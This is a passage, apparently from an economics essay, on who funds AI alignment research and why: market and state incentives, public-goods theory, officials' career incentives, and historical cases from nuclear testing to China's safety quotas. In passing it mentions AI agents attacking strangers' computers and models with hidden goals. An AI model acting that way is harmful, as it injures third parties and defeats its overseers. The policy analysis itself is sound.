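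The provider moves first. Each agency then negotiates a fee with it, decides how much training to do and competes for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suit each agency's work less well. The b term is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, β sets how fast that cost falls as the data grow, and a is everything else.

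Each agency trains until its total, k + n^ρ, reaches a target that depends on how much profit it would gain from lower costs. Part of that profit comes from customers it takes from the other agencies, so the target is higher than the level that would maximise the whole industry's profits. With five agencies, β equal to 1 and fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the target under Tsoy's formulas is 53% above that level, but 3% below the level that would be best for the companies and their customers together. If the services are closer substitutes, at 0.8, the target is 91% above the level that is best for the industry and 9% above the level that is best for companies and customers together. The agencies therefore invest more than is best for the industry, but whether they also invest too much when customers are counted depends on how hard they compete.

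The provider is more likely to do too little. Its training helps all five agencies, but it bargains with each one separately and keeps only part of the gain. If it gets half of the gain from each deal through a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by use, and the services are at 0.5 on the scale, it collects about 18%. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't lead to that.

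As long as the agencies do some training of their own, the provider's shortfall does not make the chatbots less safe, because each agency makes up the difference. Five companies pay for work that one could have done, which is wasteful. A subsidy to the provider would then save money without improving safety, because the agencies would cut back their own training to match. It would improve safety only if the provider was already doing all the training. Similarly, a public grant for alignment work that companies would have done anyway can leave total effort unchanged.

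Tsoy also finds that competition between providers lowers fees but not the amount of safety training. If the agencies use a free open model instead, safety is generally lower, because no provider pays for safety training that all the agencies share. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. In his main model, accidents harm the companies that use the AI, through fines or lost reputation, so these companies want fewer accidents. But a user may lose nothing when an agent attacks a stranger's computers. The provider's training is also not fully a public good, because the provider can refuse access to customers who don't pay. A published method also helps other providers' customers, whom its inventor can't charge. His model is good support for the claim that markets pay for safe products, but it doesn't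 show whether they pay for research on dangers that no customer has met.

### When safety work also makes models stronger

Ouyang's method made models easier to direct and also much more useful, which probably drew more money into building them. Blomquist and colleagues call this link the "safety-capability paradox". They think researchers can separate some safety work, such as monitoring tools, safety tests, incident reports and ways to shut a model down, from work on capabilities. They consider it harder to separate research on alignment, on reliability and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Because the two kinds of work can be hard to tell apart, a company can present ordinary improvements as safety research.

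This complicates the case for a subsidy. Some of the effects on other people may be harmful, and these count as negative terms in Samuelson's sum. Suppose a new method would cut the chance that the next generation of models causes a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but would also make that generation arrive a year sooner. If the lost year of ordinary safety research would have cut the chance to 8%, the method would make everyone less safe. A grant for this kind of work may also be unnecessary, because the company can expect to earn back its cost.

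Capability advances can also help safety, since some safety measures need capable models to work. A government that paid only for research with no effect on capability might exclude much of what alignment researchers consider most useful. And governments that see AI as a source of military or economic advantage may not want to publish methods that would make a rival's models more capable, even if the methods would also make them safer. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing such results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only the safety principles. Either choice would make the research less open, and so less of a public good.

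### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Samuelson's rule adds up benefits, but it doesn't specify how separate efforts combine to produce them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall beside their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island's safety depends on the resident who builds the least. He contrasted this with several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where only the best shot matters. Scott Barrett applied the distinction to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, because the disease could survive wherever vaccination had failed. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best effort, because one country could do it on behalf of the whole world.

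Blomquist and colleagues apply both ideas to AI. They suggest concentrating resources on breakthroughs that everyone could use, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, and building basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI. They class shared safety standards as a third kind of good, in which contributions add up.

Discovering an alignment method is close to the best-shot case, because a good method has to be discovered only once. But nobody knows which approach will succeed, so several attempts are worth more than one. If five independent teams each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

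Applying the method everywhere is closer to the weakest-link case. Suppose three developers have independent risks of causing a catastrophe, 1% for two of them and 10% for the third. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.8%. If the two careful developers eliminated their own risk, the overall chance would still be 10%. If instead the third adopted their methods and cut its risk to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 3%.

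Even when a safety method is free to copy, using it may take computing time, delay a release or make the model less helpful. A developer racing its competitors will weigh these drawbacks when deciding whether to use it. A grant can therefore pay for the discovery but will not by itself get the most reckless developer to adopt it. Getting that developer to adopt it requires rules, or research that reduces the drawbacks enough for developers to use the method without falling behind.

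The incentives to contribute also differ. With a best-shot good, one party with enough at stake may pay for everybody, and the others can safely do nothing. With a weakest-link good, effort beyond that of the least careful party achieves little, so the others have reason to help that party improve. Such help was easier to give against smallpox, where rich countries did not want others to fail, than it would be between AI companies or rival powers.

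Blomquist and colleagues are cautious about describing safety as a public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may find it easier to avoid their share of it. Companies may also do less research if they expect to have to give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules written elsewhere will slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations.

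### What states pay for

A government can tax its own citizens but not those of other countries, so governments free-ride on each other too. Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good and expects each government to hope that others will pay for it. In the invented example, suppose each country's share of the public's $900 million gain matches its share of world income. The United States, with about a quarter, would gain about $225 million and should pay for the $100 million project alone. Britain, with a little over 3%, would gain about $30 million and should leave the project to the United States.

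Britain has been one of the most active funders. In 2023 its government set aside £100 million for the team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does its own research. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, free to everyone. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for outside researchers, with partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Canada gave its own institute C$50 million over five years, and the US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly funded by philanthropists.

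Together these commitments come to about a quarter of a billion dollars over several years. Some of that money is for work other than alignment, such as the British institute's research on misuse, and the total leaves out other public programmes. But it would have to be hundreds of times larger to reach the $100 billion a year that Charles Jones considers easy to justify for the United States alone.

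Britain's spending suggests that national shares of the benefit don't fully explain how much governments spend. A country may want influence over the companies and international rules, or its ministers may think the danger is much greater than the example assumes. Leigh advises a country of Australia's size to excel in one narrow area, such as evaluating models or cybersecurity, and to share the work through the international network of AI safety institutes. That makes sense for research, where one good result serves everyone, as long as the members don't all choose the same area.

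Public researchers also depend on companies for much of what they study. A government can pay for an interpretability project (work on what happens inside a model), but the most capable models belong to companies, which decide who may look inside them. Leigh adds that governments find it hard to take political credit for prevention, because when it works, nothing happens. Emergencies are visible, so they attract money more easily.

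### Asteroid detection

The United States has nonetheless paid for decades to prevent asteroid and comet impacts, a kind of catastrophe that most voters will never see. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some larger than the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It announced in 2011 that it had reached 90%. In 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

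Leigh credits better detection with lowering the risk from asteroids over recent decades. Searching the sky lowers the estimated danger by ruling out collisions, and it would give the world time to deflect an asteroid that was on its way to Earth. Other countries can use the results without paying, but the United States still paid for most of the work, as the best-shot account predicts for a rich country with a lot to lose.

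The state was slow, however. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but it had found fewer than half by then. In 2022 NASA proposed a two-year delay to a space telescope designed for the search, to free money for other missions. Chevalier's estimate of at most $3 billion for the whole effort is about twelve times the AI commitments listed above, but it covers a much longer period.

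Asteroids are also an easier case than AI because no company profits from raising the risk of an impact, and no government falls behind its rivals by looking for asteroids. The nearest parallel to the safety-capability problem is that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. NASA could put most of its early effort into telescopes, which can't deflect asteroids. Alignment researchers have some similarly low-risk tools, such as monitoring and incident reports, but they also need to experiment on the capable models that pose the danger.

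## Who pays inside a state when a public project causes a disaster

Unlike NASA, which did not create the asteroids it searches for, a state that built advanced AI would create a danger and also decide how much to spend on guarding against it, as private developers do now. In textbooks, a company counts what its owners would lose in a disaster, while a government is supposed to count the losses of every citizen. If governments did decide this way, taking over a developer would remove much of the externality.

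### What a state counts and what an official counts

A state that counted all its citizens' losses, D, would spend on safety until

−p′(x) · D = 1

A company's owners follow the same rule, except that they count their own losses instead of D. The state would still spend too little from the world's point of view, because D leaves out foreigners' losses.

The person who sets the budget is an official, though, and an official would personally bear only a sliver of D. Let v be what a disaster would cost that official, in votes, reputation or conscience. Let c be what one more dollar of safety spending costs them, in delay or in money taken from other plans. The official stops at

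−p′(x) · v = c

The result is right for the country only if v/c happens to equal D, and nothing about public ownership guarantees that.

The hypothetical catastrophe described earlier would do $5 trillion of damage and has a 10% chance of happening, which halves with every $10 billion of safety spending. Suppose that the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, so that two of the ten percentage points fall in any four-year term, and that a quarter of the damage would fall on Americans.

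| Whose losses the decision counts | Amount | Spending on safety | Chance of disaster left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | $5 trillion | $51 billion | 0.3% |
| All Americans | $1.25 trillion | $31 billion | 1.2% |
| The owners of an $850 billion company | $850 billion | $26 billion | 1.7% |
| Americans, during one presidential term | $250 billion | $8 billion | 5.8% |

Ignoring harm to foreigners lowers spending by $20 billion, and ignoring harm after the president's term lowers it by another $23 billion. A president who did both would be much less careful than the company. The last row is an extreme case, since most presidents care at least a little about what happens under their successors. To be as careful as the company, the president would have to count about two thirds of the harm to Americans.

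Delays in research make the problem worse. If a research programme took six years to produce results and then halved the yearly risk, it would prevent 3.5 percentage points of risk over the 20 years. None of that benefit would come in the president's first term, and only half a point would come by the end of a second.

### A selfish country should still spend heavily

Shulman and Thornley argue that when the possible harm is extinction, even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have reason to spend a lot on preventing it. The conclusion holds even if lives are worth far less than governments normally assume. In *Catastrophe*, his 2004 book on catastrophic risks, the American judge Richard Posner valued a life at $50,000, when US agencies used about $7 million, because he wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even at that value. Jonathan Wiener's 2005 review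 of the book points out that economic theory does not support so low a figure.

At $50,000 each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $17 trillion. If the 10% risk were a risk of extinction, the two percentage points that fall in a single term would be an expected loss of $340 billion. A programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone. The public programmes described earlier, across several countries, total about $250 million over several years.

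Harm to foreigners therefore cannot explain why a government spends so little. Officials may honestly think that the risk is tiny, that money would not reduce it, or that a rival state would build the same system anyway. If the risk were 0.01% instead of 10%, the $34 billion would shrink to $34 million, and present spending would look generous. But if a government accepts a risk of several per cent and believes that research helps, these reasons do not explain its neglect, which must have a good deal to do with what its officials stand to lose.

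### Tabarrok's argument and the replies

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) concludes that governments will ignore the risk from AI and speed up its most dangerous uses. He assumes that nearly all the harm from an existential catastrophe lies outside any one government's borders and beyond the next election. He argues that officials gain little from avoiding such harm, citing public debt and climate change, but do gain from developing military technology quickly. His example is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly, holding back civilian power while racing each other to build weapons.

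Tabarrok's argument against regulation applies even more directly to a government that builds AI itself. He expects governments to train larger models of their own, and thinks they may be less interested in safety techniques than companies are, or less skilled at them.

His premise about borders is true but does little to support his conclusion. About 96% of humanity lives outside the United States, yet the loss to the remaining 4% would justify large spending. The premise about elections depends on when the danger comes. If the 10% risk fell within five years instead of 20, eight of the ten percentage points would fall in a single four-year term. Amodei's forecast of a dangerous group of agents within 6 to 12 months is incompatible with the claim that the harm will come only after the next election. The claim about military speed has more support, from the nuclear record and from the models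 in which states race at an expected loss.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong, but want to try it because they expect a world without it to do worse. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which many countries could see the work and vote on each major training run. Its delegates would consider harm to more people than the officials running a national project would, though they would still be officials with careers at home.

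Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more worried. He thought governments might plausibly cause a catastrophe by being worse at alignment than companies would have been, and he had seen little in-depth analysis of this possibility.

The commenter cousin_it found it odd to distrust governments for looking only to the end of a term and then rely on companies that look only to the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners look further ahead. A farmer about to retire has reason to preserve the soil, because exhausting it would lower the farm's sale price. A politician about to leave office has nothing to sell and so lacks this incentive.

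This is an advantage of private ownership, and is why the company in the table counts all 20 years of risk. But a buyer can test soil much more easily than find a hidden fault in an AI model. A share price also cannot fall below zero however large the disaster, and in Pinter's model it need not reflect the danger at all. cousin_it also objected that the argument proves too much, since democracy would be pointless if representatives served only themselves, and that voters can choose people who care about what happens after their term.

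Seth Herd, another commenter, suggested that most officials had not heard the case in detail, and that some of them care about their children and grandchildren. His explanation was easier to believe in 2024 than after the events of 2026. Tabarrok's claim that no government would consider rules on misalignment is also out of date, although the White House accord of September 2026 set no penalties.

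### What voters reward

Natural disasters are a better test of officials' incentives than AI because most of the harm falls within the country, nobody doubts that floods happen, and researchers can measure how well prevention works. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares votes in American counties with federal disaster spending across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief but only $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

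Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on disaster preparation over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. By their estimate, each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year cycle and about $15 over time, after allowing for interest and depreciation.

Spending on disaster preparation had no detectable effect on the vote for the president's party, while disaster relief won the party about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a head increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points.

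Healy and Malhotra found little sign that the electoral calendar explains this, although Tabarrok would expect it to. Voters ignored preparation even when a project started and finished within one term, and relief in the year before an election affected their votes about as much as relief over three years. The form of relief mattered more, since voters rewarded direct payments to people but not spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. By that account, voters would give little credit for alignment research, which sends them no direct payments, and a longer term of office might not make a president more willing to fund it.

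The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably save less than the best earlier ones did. But even a return well below that would justify more spending. An extra dollar per person in 2000, about $291 million in all, would have been worth roughly $4 billion on these figures.

A later study by Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, reported in Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021), suggests that people oppose spending on preparation because they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never lived through a disaster. According to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators underestimate how much the public wants preparation and could win votes by providing it. The findings are compatible, because people may want protection and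 still not notice which politician funded it. If so, a government could improve its own incentives by publicising what it prevents.

A dramatic event can also change what voters notice, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording alone to explain. Americans also spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 2001, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to how visible that security was.

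### Budgets that do not depend on results

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave a general explanation of such failures in his 1979 article "A Theory of Nonmarket Failure". A company loses income when customers stop buying, but an agency is funded by taxes and does not lose income when its work is poor. Its output is often hard to measure, and there may be no other agency to compare it with. The agency still needs standards for judging its staff and programmes, so it develops its own, which Wolf called "internalities". His examples include a bigger budget, more advanced technology and control of information that others lack.

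A state AI laboratory could easily adopt all of these. Its managers could show a minister a larger model every year, but would struggle to show that a model's goals were sound. Wolf also described "derived externalities", side effects of a public programme that fall outside the responsible agency's concerns, such as pollution from a weapons plant. Private AI developers share part of the problem, because their customers can't measure alignment either and their engineers also like advanced technology, but they lose sales when a product visibly fails.

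The Hungarian economist János Kornai found that when state-owned firms in socialist economies lost money, the state usually covered the loss with a subsidy, a tax concession or a loan, and managers came to expect this. He called it a soft budget constraint. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to control costs, including the cost of accidents.

Soft budgets, in which the state covers an organization's losses, can both help and harm safety. A state laboratory does not have to skip tests to stay solvent, as a company running out of cash might. But an accident will not bankrupt it either, and the treasury will probably pay for the damage. Private developers can have soft budgets too, since a government may rescue one that it considers indispensable to national security.

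### Suing the government

Sovereign immunity limits the pressure that victims of a state project can apply by suing, because it bars lawsuits against a state without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the US Congress broadly consented to negligence claims, but made an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve a judgement about policy. The exception protects the government even when officials abuse their discretion.

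The choice of how long to test a model before using it looks like such a decision. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the exception does not cover an official who breaks a specific, binding rule. Victims would therefore have a better chance against a laboratory with precise safety rules than against one that left safety to its managers' judgement. A government that expected lawsuits would have a reason to keep its rules vague.

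A successful lawsuit puts little pressure on the people who made the mistake. Since 1956 a permanent Treasury fund has paid most court awards against the federal government, so the money usually does not come from the agency's budget. Since 1988 federal employees have also been personally immune from ordinary negligence claims over their work.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada. It preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so fallout drifted over small towns in Nevada and Utah. This reduced the number of people exposed, as a careful agency would want, but it put the danger on people with little political influence.

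Fallout from early nuclear tests damaged photographic film, and after Eastman Kodak threatened to sue in 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission began giving film manufacturers advance notice of tests. It gave no such notice to families whose children drank milk from cows that grazed downwind, although milk was the main route by which radioactive iodine reached people. In 1997, researchers working from a National Cancer Institute study estimated that the iodine would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the United States, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

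Nearly 1,200 people sued over the tests in *Allen v. United States*. In 1984 a federal judge decided 24 sample cases and held the government liable in ten, largely because officials had failed to warn people and to measure their exposure properly. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987, ruling that the conduct of the tests and the information given to the public were discretionary functions, for which the government could not be held liable. Appeal judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result but remarked that many people would be surprised that the rule that "the king can do no wrong" still applied.

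In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a scheme to pay $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests and later developed certain cancers. By 2024 the scheme had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people, including uranium miners and workers at the test sites. Congress let it lapse that year, then revived it in 2025 and raised the payment to $100,000.

The original payment was $50,000, or 1/200 of the $10 million at which US agencies now value a life. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, because claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, and many would have fallen ill anyway. But the first cheques came in 1992, about 41 years after the first test, and taxpayers paid them. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission by then, so the money did not come out of its budget.

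People outside the United States fared worse. The American government also tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it administered for the United Nations. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the fund meant to pay them had started with $150 million. States do give less weight to harm outside their borders, but even the victims in Utah, who were citizens and voters, waited decades for compensation.

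### The weapons plants and Sverdlovsk

Cleaning up the plants that made the bombs will cost much more. The Department of Energy, which inherited them, estimates its future clean-up costs at more than $500 billion. At the recent rate of about $8 billion a year, the work would take some 60 years. At Hanford in Washington state, which produced plutonium from 1944 to 1987, 177 underground tanks hold about 210 million litres of radioactive and chemical waste, and officials believe about a third of the tanks have leaked.

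Each year's managers could meet their production targets and leave the waste to somebody else. Despite the size of the bill, that choice may have been reasonable during the war, when speed could justifiably come first and nobody fully understood the waste. Those reasons are weaker for the four decades that followed. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Local people learned of it in 1986, when the government published the documents.

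Private companies ran most of these plants under contract, usually with a government promise to cover their liabilities, so the record reflects the conduct of contractors as well as public managers. FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989 to investigate environmental crimes. Its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine, and prosecutors charged no individuals. Cleaning the site cost taxpayers about $7 billion, nearly 400 times the fine.

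Officials may have little to fear from a disaster when the state also controls the news, as it did in the Soviet Union. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Admitting the truth would have exposed a breach of the treaty against biological weapons, so a cover-up helped the state's foreign policy and protected the officials. Two local pathologists kept tissue samples, which later helped to show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

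In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region in 1979, acknowledged that the military was to blame. His government improved the pensions of the victims' families.

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often state projects cause harm. They are still evidence about who bears the harm. The people hurt in Nevada, at Hanford and in Sverdlovsk were nearly all citizens of the country that hurt them, yet the officials responsible faced almost no consequences.

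### Late payment and elections

No AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which Lawfare reports may have cost the United States $16 trillion. A government could not pay that at once either, but it can tax and borrow for generations. The United States is still paying for Hanford more than 80 years after the plant opened.

Companies have tried to avoid paying such bills. The energy company Kerr-McGee moved many of its old pollution liabilities, including uranium mines on Navajo land, into a separate firm called Tronox, which went bankrupt in 2009. In 2014 a lawsuit recovered $5.15 billion from the company that had bought Kerr-McGee. A state cannot shed its debts to its own citizens this way, but it can deny that it owes them anything.

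Compensation that is certain but delayed protects victims better than it deters officials. A manager in 1951 had no reason to worry about a tax that other people would pay in 1992. To deter such a manager, the cost would have to fall on them or a superior while they could still do something about it.

Elections can punish officials for a disaster, at least when people see the harm and know whom to blame. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina, and the president's party still suffered heavy losses in the elections of 2006 and 2008, though voters had other grievances too. A legislature can also hold hearings and cut a budget, which is more than outsiders can do to a private company's managers. Secrecy weakens these checks even in a democracy. The Soviet anthrax leak stayed officially hidden for 13 years and the Hanford release in the United States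 for 37.

None of these checks would work after a catastrophe that destroyed the state itself. Wiener pointed out in a 2016 article, "The Tragedy of the Uncommons", that a disaster that removes all the judges also removes the threat of punishment. The same holds for voters and legislators, and the state could not keep paying for decades.

Smaller accidents might still teach officials to be careful, if any happen first. Weil accepts that the prospect of liability will probably be too weak a deterrent when near misses are unlikely, and elections have the same problem. In his 2005 review, Wiener contrasted a shrinking forest, where rising prices and visible damage warn people, with a sudden catastrophe, which may leave no chance to respond. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI gives some warnings, though perhaps not of its worst failures.

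Public fear could make up for some of the missing experience. Wiener cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which found that people sometimes overrate rare and dreaded dangers while neglecting routine ones. A government whose voters dreaded an AI disaster would have a reason to prevent one before it happened, provided the voters could tell whether its laboratories were careful.

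## Career and prestige incentives in government programmes

The officials who ran the Nevada tests and the Hanford waste tanks had little to fear from courts or voters, but they had careers to consider. An official who will never be penalised for an accident may still work hard to impress whoever makes the next senior appointment. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way hopes of promotion affect present behaviour. Whether career concerns make a state project safer depends mostly on what the people who decide on promotions can see.

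### Working for the next job

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982. A manager earns a fixed wage, and no contract ties pay to results. Nobody, including the manager, knows exactly how talented the manager is. In each period,

output = talent + effort + luck

and employers observe only the output. After a good year they think more highly of the manager's talent and offer more for the next job, so the manager has a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. But a manager who stopped trying would look less talented than before, and so has to keep it up.

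Career incentives are usually strongest early on, when employers know little about a person and each new result changes their opinion. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects mathematical errors in the original paper's treatment of this point, but the results do not change qualitatively.

Holmström also showed that career concerns can make managers avoid risks that would be good for their employer. Suppose employers think there is a 50% chance that a manager is talented, and a project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under an untalented one. Success would raise the employers' estimate to 67%, and failure would lower it to 25%. Since the project has a 60% chance of success overall, the estimate would stay at 50% on average. A manager who dislikes risk therefore has nothing to gain from the project and has reason to claim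 that no project was worth proposing.

The head of a state laboratory takes a career risk by thoroughly testing a new AI model for hidden goals. The result would be valuable to the public, but it would also show how well the laboratory had done its work. If no superior has asked for the test, the head can protect a good reputation by not running it.

### Work that superiors cannot see

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) argues that career concerns matter at least as much in government as in companies, because agencies rarely pay for results. Paying officials only for the part of their work that is easy to measure would lead them to neglect the rest. Career concerns can replace bonuses only if the people who grant promotions can see an official's performance and judge from it how well the official would do in a later job. The official must also care enough about the future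 for the effort to be worthwhile.

Suppose the head of a state laboratory works on both capability and safety, and superiors judge the head's talent from the results of each. In a version of Holmström's model with two tasks, one more unit of effort on a task raises the superiors' estimate of talent by

clarity of that task / (clarity of the first impression + clarity of both tasks)

Clarity is one divided by the variance of luck, so it is high when results depend little on chance. Suppose the first impression of the head has a clarity of 1, capability results are easy to read and have a clarity of 4, and safety results are mostly noise and have a clarity of 0.04. An extra unit of effort then improves the head's reputation by 0.79 if spent on capability and by 0.008 if spent on safety. A head who cared only about promotion would gain 100 times as much from capability work.

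Superiors struggle to judge a programme head's safety work because they cannot see the disasters it prevents. Suppose a careful head leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one leaves 1%. If superiors initially think either type equally likely, five years without a disaster will raise their estimate that the head is careful from 50% to only 51%, even though a careful head's annual risk is a tenth of a careless one's. They would notice a two-month launch delay immediately.

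Tirole added that neglect can sustain itself. Superiors who expect officials to ignore a task learn nothing about talent from its results. They therefore disregard those results, which gives officials good reason to ignore the task. His example is a defence programme officer who gives little attention to cost because superiors judge officers on whether programmes start and keep going. The same mechanism would reward work on safety if everyone expected safety to count. Tirole thought that a clear statement of an agency's mission or a forceful leader could produce this shift in expectations. Professional standards may also help, since an alignment researcher who hopes to impress peers has a career reason to be thorough even if the minister never notices.

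Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, found that specialised officials work harder, because incentives weaken when an agency pursues several missions and weaken further when outsiders are unsure which one it is pursuing. This is a reason to give alignment work to people who are not responsible for delivering a launch, although they would also need the authority to stop one.

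### Bigger budgets or more independence

William Niskanen, an American economist who had worked in the Defense Department, assumed in the late 1960s that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. In his model, the bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a lump sum, and only the bureau knows what the work costs. As Miller and Moe summarise his conclusion, the bureau uses this advantage to win a larger budget and produce more than is best for society.

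Suppose a country gains 10Q − Q² billion dollars from Q large training runs, each of which costs $6 billion. Two runs would be best, since they are worth $16 billion and cost $12 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. Niskanen's bureau would ask for four, which are worth $24 billion and cost $24 billion. The legislature might agree, since it would be no worse off than with no programme, but the country would lose the $4 billion it could have gained from two runs.

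Niskanen's model, in which officials seek larger budgets, does not predict that a state laboratory would neglect safety research. A laboratory that wanted a larger budget would welcome a large alignment team if the legislature would pay for one. It would have less reason to take precautions that bring in no money, such as waiting. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) describes the evidence for the model as mixed. Niskanen later allowed for officials who care about income and perks instead of the budget itself, and in 1991 he recognised that some are zealots for what their bureau produces. He said he had been a zealot for efficiency while in government.

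The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a different account in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*. He thought that agency heads often value independence more than size and turn down tasks that would bring rivals, critics or unfamiliar work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long resisted giving the FBI responsibility for narcotics. Wilson also observed that an agency with a strong sense of mission pays little attention to anything outside it. He noted, in a passage that Tirole quotes, that American admirals who had made their careers on aircraft carriers did not press for more minesweepers, and that CIA intelligence officers worried too little about counterintelligence.

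If a minister offered a weapons laboratory money for alignment research, Niskanen would expect its head to accept. Wilson would expect some reluctance and, if the laboratory's mission was to build the strongest system, little enthusiasm for the work afterwards. Tirole conjectured that officials refuse unfamiliar tasks because they do not know whether they would be good at them, but acknowledged that fear of more oversight might be a better explanation. A budget line for alignment is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory's best people will work on it.

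Wilson also classified agencies by what their managers can observe. In what he called a procedural organisation, such as an army in peacetime, managers can see what staff do but not whether it works, so they tend to judge staff on whether they follow the rules. Managers of an alignment office could likewise count the tests it had run without knowing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model, and staff could earn promotion by running many easy tests.

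### What happened when China tied promotion to safety

The Chinese government has tied officials' careers to safety goals, so its experience is useful evidence on whether better career incentives work. In 2004 it gave each province "death ceilings", limits on the number of accidental deaths of various kinds. Officials in a province that exceeded them could lose their chance of promotion.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings. If a province had a ceiling of 1,000 and a true average close to it, chance alone would move the annual total by about 30 in either direction, so totals of 1,010 should be nearly as common as totals of 990. Instead, in every category, Fisman and Wang found many reports just below the ceiling and far fewer just above it. Last-minute safety drives might explain a little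 of this, but officials can control reports much more precisely than accidents.

The programme may still have saved lives. Provinces that also gave safety incentives to city officials reported larger falls in deaths, though false reports could account for part of that difference too. China's official total of accidental deaths fell from about 127,000 in 2005 to about 72,000 in 2012, though many other things changed in those years. Each year's ceiling depended on the previous year's deaths, so officials also had a reason not to reduce deaths too far. However, Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials inflated the numbers to keep their ceilings high. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who designs such incentives should expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measures.

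River pollution provides a more reliable test because the central government ran the monitoring stations itself. Chinese provincial leaders had little reason to clean up rivers near their downstream borders, where the next province would suffer most of the harm. In 2005 the central government set binding targets for chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of how much oxygen the pollution in water uses up, and threatened officials who missed them with demerits or removal. It also held upstream provinces responsible for pollution downstream.

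*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) compared readings from 127 stations on provincial borders with those from 372 other stations between 2004 and 2010. In 2005 the average chemical oxygen demand (COD) was 10.5 milligrams per litre at border stations and 7.0 elsewhere. Between 2004 and 2010, COD fell by about 4.1 milligrams per litre more at border stations than at the others. It fell faster where the Communist Party secretaries on both sides were 60 or younger and so could still hope for promotion. The pulp and paper industry, which produced about a third of industrial COD, also opened new mills farther from border stations than before.

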